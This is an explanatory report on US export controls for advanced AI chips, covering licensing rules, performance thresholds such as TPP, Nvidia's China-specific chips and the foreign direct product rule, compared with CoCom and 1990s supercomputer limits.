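# Export controls on advanced AI chips, compared with earlier technology export bans

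## What an export control is and how AI chips came under one

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad. States have long used such controls to keep rivals from getting weapons and the means to make them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them, chiefly against China, to the most powerful AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the official purpose is to sustain the American lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's development of competitive capabilities, including military ones.

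The United States and its allies imposed similar controls on the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War, embargoing computers, metalworking machinery and telephone systems. Galeev and Sastry observe in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that think tanks in both China and the United States now compare the two efforts. In both cases, a controlling state imposes the restriction on a target state.

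### Licences, lists and refusals

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for the current controls. It gives the president broad authority over exports and has no expiry date, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of the Cold War embargo with the chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

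AI chips are an awkward case of dual use because the same processor can rank videos for a social media company or train a model for cyber-espionage, and nothing in the hardware separates the two jobs. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to separate them by purpose in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of a rule that took effect in November 2026. It exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. Its reasons for controlling other uses included concerns about weapons development and disinformation.

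To find out whether a sale needs a licence, an exporter has to check two lists. The Commerce Control List describes products in technical terms and gives each kind a classification number (the most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090). Whether a product on this list needs a licence depends on its destination. The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy, and sending listed goods to any of them requires a licence. The first Trump administration relied mostly on the Entity List, especially its listing of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The Biden administration added more organisations but relied more on controls by technology and country.

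Companies can get around controls that list them by name by reorganising. Huawei sold its phone business, Honor, to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never listed Honor, which then resumed buying American technology, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending listings to affiliates of listed companies, but suspended it two months later. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

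BIS reviews each licence application under the policy it has announced for that kind of sale. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless something is wrong. Under case-by-case review, they decide each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a special reason to approve. When newspapers report that the United States has "banned" a chip, the legal rule is usually a licence requirement with a presumption of denial. BIS said in October 2023 that it can still consider and approve individual applications under this presumption.

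The distinction between a ban and a licence requirement matters because a lot of trade has continued under licence. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, while both were on the Entity List. A licence sets the most that a company may ship, so the actual trade was probably smaller. The government can also tighten or relax the controls very quickly, because BIS can change its rules under the 2018 Act without prior notice, public comment or a vote in Congress. A Chinese buyer whose supplier holds a licence today therefore cannot be sure that the next application will succeed.

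US export controls also cover re-exports, which move goods from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties inside a single foreign country. But according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed that view in 2014. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent time on chips abroad that it could not lawfully import.

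Export controls are also separate from restrictions on investment. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that restricted US investment in Chinese advanced chips and some kinds of AI, alongside the chip export controls.

### What an AI chip does, and who makes it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. To run the model, a computer multiplies the input by the weights, layer after layer, to produce an answer. To train it, the computer does the same with enormous amounts of text or images and adjusts the weights a little after each batch. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and most of it can happen at the same time. An AI chip does many thousands of these simple calculations at once, so it is far faster at this job than an ordinary processor, which works through a few long sequences of varied instructions.

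A single advanced AI chip is still far too slow to train the largest models. In January 2025 BIS proposed to control the weights of certain models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip in the class of the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so it would need about 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to perform that many. Thirty thousand such chips running at their peak would need about 39 days. Real training runs take perhaps two or three times as long, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

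The speed of the connections between chips matters because the weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory. Engineers spread the model over many chips, which have to exchange results at every step, and fast processors sit idle if the links are slow. After BIS restricted Nvidia's best chips in October 2022, the company made a version for China, the A800, with the link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. A sister chip, the H800, was good enough for the Chinese company DeepSeek to use for its language model.

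No single country makes an AI chip from start to finish. Nvidia and its rival AMD design the circuits using specialised software. A chip factory then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, a step called fabrication. For the most advanced designs, the factory usually belongs to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Other firms, led by SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough for it to keep working. Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one working unit. All of these factories depend on toolmakers such as ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials in the United States. Some stages are chokepoints, meaning they have so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut off everyone downstream. American controls have by now applied to every part of the chain.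 They were extended to finished chips and tools in 2022, to memory and packaging equipment in 2024, and briefly to design software in 2025. BIS dropped the software requirement when China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree technology embargoes on communist states from 1949 to 1994. By the end it had 17 members, including most of NATO and Japan. CoCom had no treaty, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes it as an informal "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of forbidden technology, which came to include computers and software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and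 power-generating equipment. Some early choices were odd, such as typewriters, which Galeev and Sastry mention. A related body, ChinCom, covered China, and its embargo was stricter and more punitive because it was a reaction to China's part in the Korean War. Each member government enforced the controls itself, and only the United States controlled what happened to its goods after they reached a first foreign buyer. From the late 1970s American officials focused less on finished products and more on design and manufacturing know-how, because they thought a rival who could make a computer was more dangerous than one who had bought it. The present controls on chipmaking tools follow the same reasoning.

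CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is much looser. Its 42 participants share a list of sensitive goods and exchange information about their exports, but each decides for itself what to license, and the agreement names no target states. Russia is a participant and has obstructed updates to the list as its relations with the West have worsened. China is outside the arrangement, and the participants have never agreed to treat it as a target. The arrangement could hardly have run an embargo on China, and the United States did not try to make it do so. The United States acted under its own law and then negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, the governments that mattered most for chipmaking tools.

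### The chip controls in order

BIS has revised its rules on AI chips repeatedly since 2022, sometimes to loosen them. The Congressional Research Service documents these revisions up to September 2025.

- October 2022: BIS required licences to send China advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and certain chipmaking tools.
- October 2023: BIS extended the requirement to the A800 and H800, and to certain dealings with Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.
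- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory and put 140 more Chinese and China-linked organisations on the Entity List.
- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license AI chip exports worldwide.
- April 2025: BIS required a licence for the H20, the chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 rule.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it.
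- July and August 2025: BIS reversed course and licensed H20 sales, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.
- January 2026: BIS moved the more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China.
- May 2026: BIS issued guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence for advanced AI chips.
- November 2026: BIS extended licensing to chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

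The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners were exempt, most other countries faced licensing and a cap on total computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule's text remained in the regulations for eighteen months after the announcement of May 2025. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this left it unclear which parts still applied, including parts that merely restated older guidance.

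The guidance of 31 May 2026 came amid that confusion. It covers any buyer whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer itself is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) presented it as closing a gap through which Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's newest chips without a licence, though Trump administration officials disputed that any gap had existed. Beijing criticised the guidance. Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) reported that lawyers thought it more a clarification than a new curb. The lawyers seem to be right about the text, since the October 2023 rule already applied to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but some exporters may not have followed it in the meantime.

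The rule of November 2026 finally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the books. BIS filed it on 16 November and it took effect three days later. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency explained that it wanted to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. (The title reflects an executive order under which US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI.)

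Congress may soon go further than BIS has. In November, lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip-export bills after a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), published on 3 December, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested that Congress could put such measures into the annual defence bill, which West expected the president would have to sign. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that by 9 December the House's final version of the defence bill included three of the chip-export bills, but Congress had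 not yet passed it.

One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips on the level of Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The H200 may still be sold to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). If the act passes, the restriction on Blackwell-class chips will be set by statute, and BIS will not be able to lift it by changing its review policy. That would be much closer to a ban in the ordinary sense than anything in the list above.

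This history raises two questions. The first is how the chip controls differ from CoCom and other earlier technology bans in what they restrict, who has to cooperate and how much they delay the target state. The second is what changes when the target state does not trust the controlling state to keep its word, to continue supplying it, or to sell it hardware without hidden functions.

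## How the law decides which computers are too powerful to sell

Both CoCom and the current controls restrict computers according to how powerful they are. Regulators usually choose a formula that reduces a machine's specifications to one number, then require a licence for any machine that scores above a set level, called a performance threshold. Exporters can easily work out a machine's score from its data sheet. But a threshold becomes outdated as computers improve, because a score that only a few machines reach in one year may be ordinary for an office computer five years later.

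### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

In the 1990s the US government measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), sets out the calculation. An exporter worked out how fast each processing element could add and multiply, adjusted that rate for word length (the number of bits in each value the element handles), and combined the adjusted rates into a single score for the machine. The score was theoretical because it came from the design, and real programs could run much more slowly.

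The same rule raised the definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. The United States had negotiated the new figure with Japan and was still pressing for 2,000. In January 1996 it sorted the world's countries into four tiers with different limits. Tier 3 had about fifty members, including China, Russia, India and Israel. These were the main steps:

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Where it applied |
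|---|---|---|
| Before February 1994 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) | Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (6,500 for military buyers from early 2000) | Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |
| Early 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |

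GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that the government had revised the limit seven times since 1993, raising it nearly a thousandfold.

The government kept raising the limit mainly because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999 the Arms Control Association put a desktop computer with Intel's Pentium III processor at about 1,300 MTOPS, nearly seven times the score that had defined a supercomputer until 1994. Apple's desktop Power Mac G4, released that year, was fast enough to fall under the controls, and Apple made a television advertisement boasting that the US government classed it as a weapon. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that by 2004 most new desktops scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, many of them would have needed a licence for export to China.

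Buyers could also get around a limit on single machines by linking several together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when a single machine needed a licence above 28,000. GAO called the system ineffective for this reason. But officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to operate, because without a vendor's software its owners had to do much of the job scheduling and data movement by hand.

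The official case for each increase was weaker than this history suggests. The 1996 change relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be impossible to control by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence for that conclusion. The number of computer licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, and companies shipped unlicensed machines to China and Russia, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The Department of Energy did not finish its own study of the risks until two and a half years after the change. It concluded that China's nuclear weapons programme stood to gain the most from such computers.

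Similarly, in 2002 the White House justified raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be widely available from ten named companies. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making them. An industry coalition had requested the change. So technical progress did put pressure on the limit, but the government also raised it early when companies asked.

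By 2000, experts had told GAO that MTOPS was outdated, partly because it did not account for clusters. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that the government had since replaced it with another unit, weighted teraflops.

### The formula for AI chips

For AI chips, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which scores a single chip where MTOPS scored a whole computer. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula as:

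TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can do, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. The letter b stands for the bit length of the numbers. Chipmakers normally advertise operations per second, which already includes the doubling, so an exporter only has to multiply the advertised speed by the bit length.

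Bit length is in the formula because chips process short numbers faster than long ones. A chip usually processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so speed multiplied by bit length is the same for both. When the products differ, the highest one counts.

Nvidia's A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% above the main threshold of 4,800. The same calculation gives very different results for three later Nvidia chips.

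| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Bit length | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | Just above |
| H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 | About half |
| H200 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 | 3.3 times |
| B300 | 14,000 | 4 | 56,000 | 11.7 times |

Even the H20, which Nvidia weakened to sell in China, is extremely fast by the standards of the older controls. The limit in 2002 was 190,000 MTOPS, or 0.19 trillion operations a second.

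A buyer could get around a limit on TPP alone by combining several small chips to get the power of a large one. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip is in the most restricted class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A second class covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

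The H20's silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9. That is below the density threshold of 3.2, and the chip's TPP is only 32 points below the threshold of 2,400. Nvidia evidently designed the chip to stay under both thresholds.

### Chips made to fit the rule

The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt to design a chip around the export rules. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The condition on links made sense after the experience with clusters, but it meant a chip could escape the rule by falling below either threshold. For the A800 and H800, Nvidia kept the TPP the same and slowed the links. The H800 had more than three times the threshold TPP and was still legal to sell in China.

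Good engineers could work around the slower links. DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that it reorganised how the chips shared their work to make up for the lost bandwidth. In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links and added one on performance density, which made it illegal to sell either chip without a licence. Nvidia announced the H20 and two lesser chips for China the following month.

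According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia's H20 has fewer processing cores than the H100 but still uses HBM3, an advanced form of high-bandwidth memory, and suits inference, or running a model after training. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory repeatedly, and its processors are often idle until they arrive. TPP doesn't measure memory, so it understates how well the H20 performs inference. BIS required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, although the chip was below all the TPP and density thresholds.

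The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) does take memory into account. Since January 2026, officials have reviewed applications for exports to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The 4,800 TPP threshold still applies, so a chip such as the H200 still needs a licence. The B300, with a TPP of 56,000, still faces a presumption of denial.

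The rule names two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. By AMD's published speeds, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. BIS seems to have decided which products to allow and then set the thresholds to fit them. The rule also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample of the chips to confirm their specifications, and it caps shipments of a product to China at half of what the company has shipped to American customers. Without that cap, a buyer could make up for weaker chips by ordering more, because a threshold limits only the power of each chip.

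### How far behind the exportable chips are

To measure the effect of these rules, Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. They calculated each chip's TPP and density, then checked which chips Nvidia could export under each version of the rules. For each year, they compared the most powerful chip on sale in the United States with the most powerful exportable one.

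The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, which could be exported under the rules in force in early 2025. The gap fell to 3.54 times once the US government agreed to H200 exports. It was also 3.54 times under the original 2022 rule, because the H800, which that rule allowed, does AI arithmetic as fast as the H200. The gap is smaller per dollar, with the B300 offering 5.16 times as much TPP as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. These per-dollar figures rely on estimates because Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these chips.

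The figure of 23.6 overstates the practical difference. It comes from peak speeds that chips cannot sustain for long. It also depends on the B300's unusual strength with 4-bit numbers, which it processes about three times as fast as 8-bit ones. With 8-bit numbers, the B300 scores 36,000, about 15 times the H20's score and 2.3 times the H200's. These lower figures are more relevant to the many developers who train their models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Memory bandwidth differs even less, since Nvidia lists about 8,000 gigabytes a second for the B300, twice the roughly 4,000 it lists for the H20.

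The study also assumes that the controls work and that no foreign company sells an equivalent chip. Its results describe what Nvidia may sell to China under licence, which can differ considerably from what Chinese companies own. The comparison is useful for that narrower purpose, and the fall from 23.6 to 3.54 shows how much a single licensing decision can change the result.

### Limits that rise and limits that stay put

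The thresholds of the 1990s and the 2020s used similar formulas but had nearly opposite effects. In the 1990s the government repeatedly raised the limit, so Chinese and Russian buyers could get better computers every few years. BIS set the 4,800 threshold in 2022 and kept it through the revisions of 2023 and 2025. The best chip China could import without a licence stayed about as powerful or got weaker, while the best American chip improved.

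If the limit is fixed, the gap between it and the best chips grows as fast as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years on average. At that rate, today's best chip will have a tenth of the leading chip's speed in under five years. The limit of 21,000 set in January 2026 will therefore become stricter each year unless BIS raises it.

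The export limits of the 1990s rose even faster than the technology improved. They went from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS in about eight years, doubling roughly every ten months. The performance of Intel's desktop processors, which were then improving very quickly, took nearly sixteen months to double. Machines with more processors explain some of the difference, but the government was clearly also letting potential rivals buy computers closer to the best available.

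The problem with a fixed limit is that it eventually applies to ordinary goods. The rule of October 2023 already covered the RTX 4090, Nvidia's graphics card for video games, and Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for China. Data-centre chips are easier to control than the personal computers of the 1990s were, because they cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from very few companies. But if consumer products keep improving and the limit stays at 4,800, BIS will have to exempt more of them or try to police a mass market, as its predecessors did.

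### Why control lists tend to grow

Governments can also tighten controls by adding new products, companies and countries to the list. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, promised to avoid this, describing the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies of military importance and open trade in everything else. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the controls were bound to expand because CoCom's did.

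One cause is that civilian and military technology are hard to separate. In the late 1970s, the US Defense Department used the Bucy Report to draw up a list of fifteen broad areas of critical technology. The report argued that even commercial computers should be controlled, because their widespread use would improve the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. That reasoning would justify controlling almost any computer. American officials now make a similar argument about China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the government encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology.

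The controls also expand in response to workarounds, as the A800 showed. The rule of October 2023 also extended licence requirements to 43 more countries, some of which had suddenly begun to trade unusual numbers of chips. In December 2024 BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking tools and on high-bandwidth memory. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains that Chinese companies had until then been able to buy huge amounts of this memory for their own AI chips. BIS set the new limits by memory bandwidth density, which is the bandwidth of a memory stack divided by its area. The control list covers stacks above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. According to CSIS, exports to China face a presumption of denial above 3.3, while stacks below that level can still go to buyers who will not use them for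 AI.

Crises also add to the list. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, American politicians were outraged to learn that the invading units had trucks from the Kama River plant, which used Western equipment that officials had considered harmless. When a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the government put six Chinese aerospace companies on the Entity List. The balloon was a fairly minor incident, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts that a serious one would lead to far more additions.

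Domestic politics also tends to favor stricter controls. Officials may annoy some exporters by controlling too much, but they would rather do that than explain to Congress why a rival's army has American equipment. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controls for personal computers even though, as The Economist pointed out, anybody could buy one in a shop. Members of Congress later attacked the Biden administration's controls as too weak. A former official in that administration recalled, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard," meaning the range of controlled technologies.

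Defenders of the small yard reasonably reply that much of this growth closed gaps in the original controls. Memory and chipmaking tools are inputs to AI chips, so adding them protects the original restriction without extending it to a new industry. CSIS supports this reading and finds the December 2024 measures broadly consistent with the aims of October 2022. The reply is less convincing for the Entity List, because the government has also added Chinese organisations to it for helping Iran's military, for activities in the South China Sea and for the surveillance of Uyghurs. Those may be good reasons to punish a company, but they have little to do with protecting a narrow set of critical technologies.

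The 1990s are the best evidence that control lists do not always grow. The limit on computing power rose almost a thousandfold, even though computers were as useful to weapons designers as ever, buyers were linking small machines into large ones, and Congress was watching closely. The Soviet Union was gone, few Americans saw China as an equal rival, and computer companies wanted the sales. CoCom had also loosened its controls during the détente of the 1970s, when its members granted thousands of exceptions a year. Lists seem to grow when the government imposing them feels threatened and to shrink when it feels safe or wants the trade.

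American policy in 2026 fits neither pattern exactly. BIS made H200 exports possible in January, but in November it extended licence requirements to chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

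## Why suppliers in other countries comply

A limit on computing power works only if the target country cannot buy equally good machines elsewhere. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, South Korea or Europe, according to CSIS. Many of the companies that make AI chips, memory and chipmaking tools are outside the United States, and their governments often want the trade.

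### Foreign availability and chokepoints

American law used to have a formal test for whether an export control was pointless. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a product had "foreign availability" if the target country could get it outside the United States, in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. A Japanese prototype would not have counted, nor would a Swiss workshop that could make five machines a year if the Soviet Union wanted five hundred.

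If the Commerce Department found that a product passed this test, it was supposed to stop requiring a licence. The president could overrule the department on national security grounds, or first try to persuade the other supplier's government to stop the sales. The act expired in 2001. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has only a general statement that unilateral controls work less well on goods widely available abroad.

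A product can have both a chokepoint and foreign availability. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. If the United States had banned only American companies from selling EUV machines, China could still have bought them from ASML. The United States can use this chokepoint only if the Dutch government cooperates or American law applies to Dutch machines.

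### Many toolmakers then, few chipmakers now

CoCom tried to control goods that many companies made. In the early 1980s, a buyer could get computer-controlled machine tools from the United States, West Germany, Japan, Italy, France or Britain, or from neutral Switzerland, which was outside CoCom. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023) reports that, after the scandal, investigators learned Kongsberg had been working with toolmakers in four other European countries since the early 1970s to sell the Soviets potentially dangerous equipment.

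Many companies also made computers, including ICL in Britain, Bull in France, Siemens in West Germany and Fujitsu in Japan. The main exception was supercomputers, nearly all of which came from the United States and Japan, so the US government negotiated its 1994 supercomputer threshold with the Japanese government.

When CoCom began in 1949, supply was more concentrated than it later became. Europe and Japan were still recovering from the war and relied on American aid, so CoCom's first control lists mostly followed American wishes. By the 1980s, Europe and Japan had excellent manufacturers of their own, which American export law often could not restrict.

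The supply of AI chips today is far more concentrated than the supply of machine tools ever was. These are rough industry estimates for 2025:

| Product or stage | Main suppliers | Share of world sales |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia (US) | 80% or more |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Over half for SK Hynix, about a fifth for each of the others |
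| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Chip design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned, based in the US) | About three-quarters between them |

The memory shares change quickly as the three makers compete for Nvidia's orders, and Nvidia's figure depends on whether one counts chips that companies such as Google design for their own use. But every company in the table is in the United States or in a country that relies on American military protection.

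High-bandwidth memory shows how much this concentration matters. By one estimate that CSIS cites, it makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. A Chinese company that designs a good processor still needs this memory. When BIS restricted it in December 2024, Huawei was buying it from the same three companies as everyone else, mostly from Samsung.

### From products to the means of making them

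A state that can't buy a product may try to make it, so a state that restricts exports also has to decide what to do about factories, tools and skills. The Bucy Report of 1976 was the most influential American attempt to answer this question. It is named after J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, who led the Defense Department panel that wrote it.

The report helped shift American controls from finished products to technology, which it defined as the specific know-how needed to design and manufacture a product. A country that buys a computer factory, with training for its engineers, can make computers for years and learn to improve them.

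Congress used this reasoning in the 1979 act. It told the Defense Department to prioritize design and manufacturing know-how, "keystone" equipment for making, inspecting and testing products, and goods that came with advanced knowledge of how to operate or maintain them.

The October 2022 rule divided chipmaking machines into two groups. Machines useful only for making advanced chips required a license for export to anywhere in China. For the many machines that can make both old and new kinds of chip, the license requirement depended on who was buying and what they planned to make.

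The historians Krige and Daniels point out that BIS's 2022 rules also restricted American citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories, even if they lived in China. Experienced engineers have much of the knowledge needed to run these factories, so controls on machines alone would not have covered it.

In 2023 BIS extended the controls to Chinese design companies that use American design software. The Congressional Research Service reports that observers saw this as an effort to stop these companies from sending advanced designs to factories abroad, especially in Taiwan.

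In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and the equipment for making it. It also tried to make multipatterning harder. This method lets a chipmaker without EUV machines use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose longer wavelength prints coarser patterns, and build up fine detail by exposing the same layer several times. China's SMIC made AI chips for Huawei this way. Multipatterning requires more steps and very precise etching and measurement, so BIS restricted more etching and measurement tools.

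Servicing is the most recent target. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates, so a factory that owns one still depends on the manufacturer. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the second Trump administration negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to keep Tokyo Electron and ASML staff from maintaining machines in Chinese factories. The United States had already asked ASML to stop servicing machines there, which would have broken the company's contracts.

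A control on servicing can partly undo a past sale. CoCom had few comparable controls, since a Soviet factory could keep a milling machine running for years with its own mechanics.

### Agreement in CoCom

CoCom relied on its members' consent. All of them had to agree before a product went on the export control list. A member that wanted to sell a listed product could ask for an exception by showing that the product no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes.

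This gave every government a veto over new controls and a reason to tolerate the others' exceptions, because it would want its own later. The Nixon administration, for example, let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped it improve its missile guidance. As Washington asked for more exceptions, so did its partners, and some ignored the rules altogether.

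The allies also suspected that American officials were using the list to help American companies. Bown reports a belief that Washington carefully defined products so that the restrictions covered European and Japanese exports but not those of American competitors. In 1984 an internal memo at the British computer maker ICL complained of "technological imperialism".

American companies complained about the controls because the United States enforced them more strictly than its partners did. The companies lost sales to European and Japanese rivals, while the Soviet military still got much of what it wanted.

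### The foreign direct product rule, step by step

The United States can also control foreign suppliers without their governments' agreement. Its foreign direct product rule applies US export law to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The first version dates from 1959, but the rule became central to chip controls only in 2020.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan. The chip has no American parts, and it will travel from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States. TSMC has to work through these steps:

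1. **How the chip is made.** The rule covers chips from a factory whose major equipment is itself a product of certain American technology or software. TSMC uses American machines for etching, coating and inspecting wafers, so its chips qualify.
2. **What the chip can do.** The version of the rule for AI chips applies to those above the performance thresholds, such as a TPP of 4,800. Since January 2025, chip factories have had to presume that an advanced processor is in the restricted class unless they have specific grounds to think otherwise, such as an approved packaging company's confirmation that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
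3. **Who will get it.** The rule applies if the chip is going to China, or to a company elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China.
4. **The licence.** If the chip meets all these conditions, TSMC needs a licence from BIS, as it would if it were shipping the chip from California. BIS would normally refuse.

If the chip is too weak to meet the condition in step 2, TSMC can usually make it. Some companies face a stricter version of the rule. In 2020 the first Trump administration used one to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed. That version covered even ordinary phone chips because it depended on who the customer was rather than on the chip's performance.

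TSMC complies with US export controls, even though the United States cannot directly enforce them in Taiwan, because the US government can fine foreign companies, seize their American assets and cut them off from American technology. TSMC could not keep its factories running for long without American machines and spare parts, and most of its revenue comes from American customers.

### The de minimis rule

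An older and simpler rule, the de minimis rule, applies US export law to a foreign product if controlled American content makes up more than a certain share of its value. The share is 25% for most goods and destinations.

If a Dutch company sells China a $40 million machine containing $8 million of controlled American parts, the American share is 20% and the company does not need an American licence under the de minimis rule. With $12 million of such parts, the share would be 30% and the company would need a licence.

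A product can fall under one rule but not the other. TSMC's chip contains no American parts, but the foreign direct product rule covers it because TSMC made it with American equipment. A European machine made without American equipment might still be covered because many of its parts are American.

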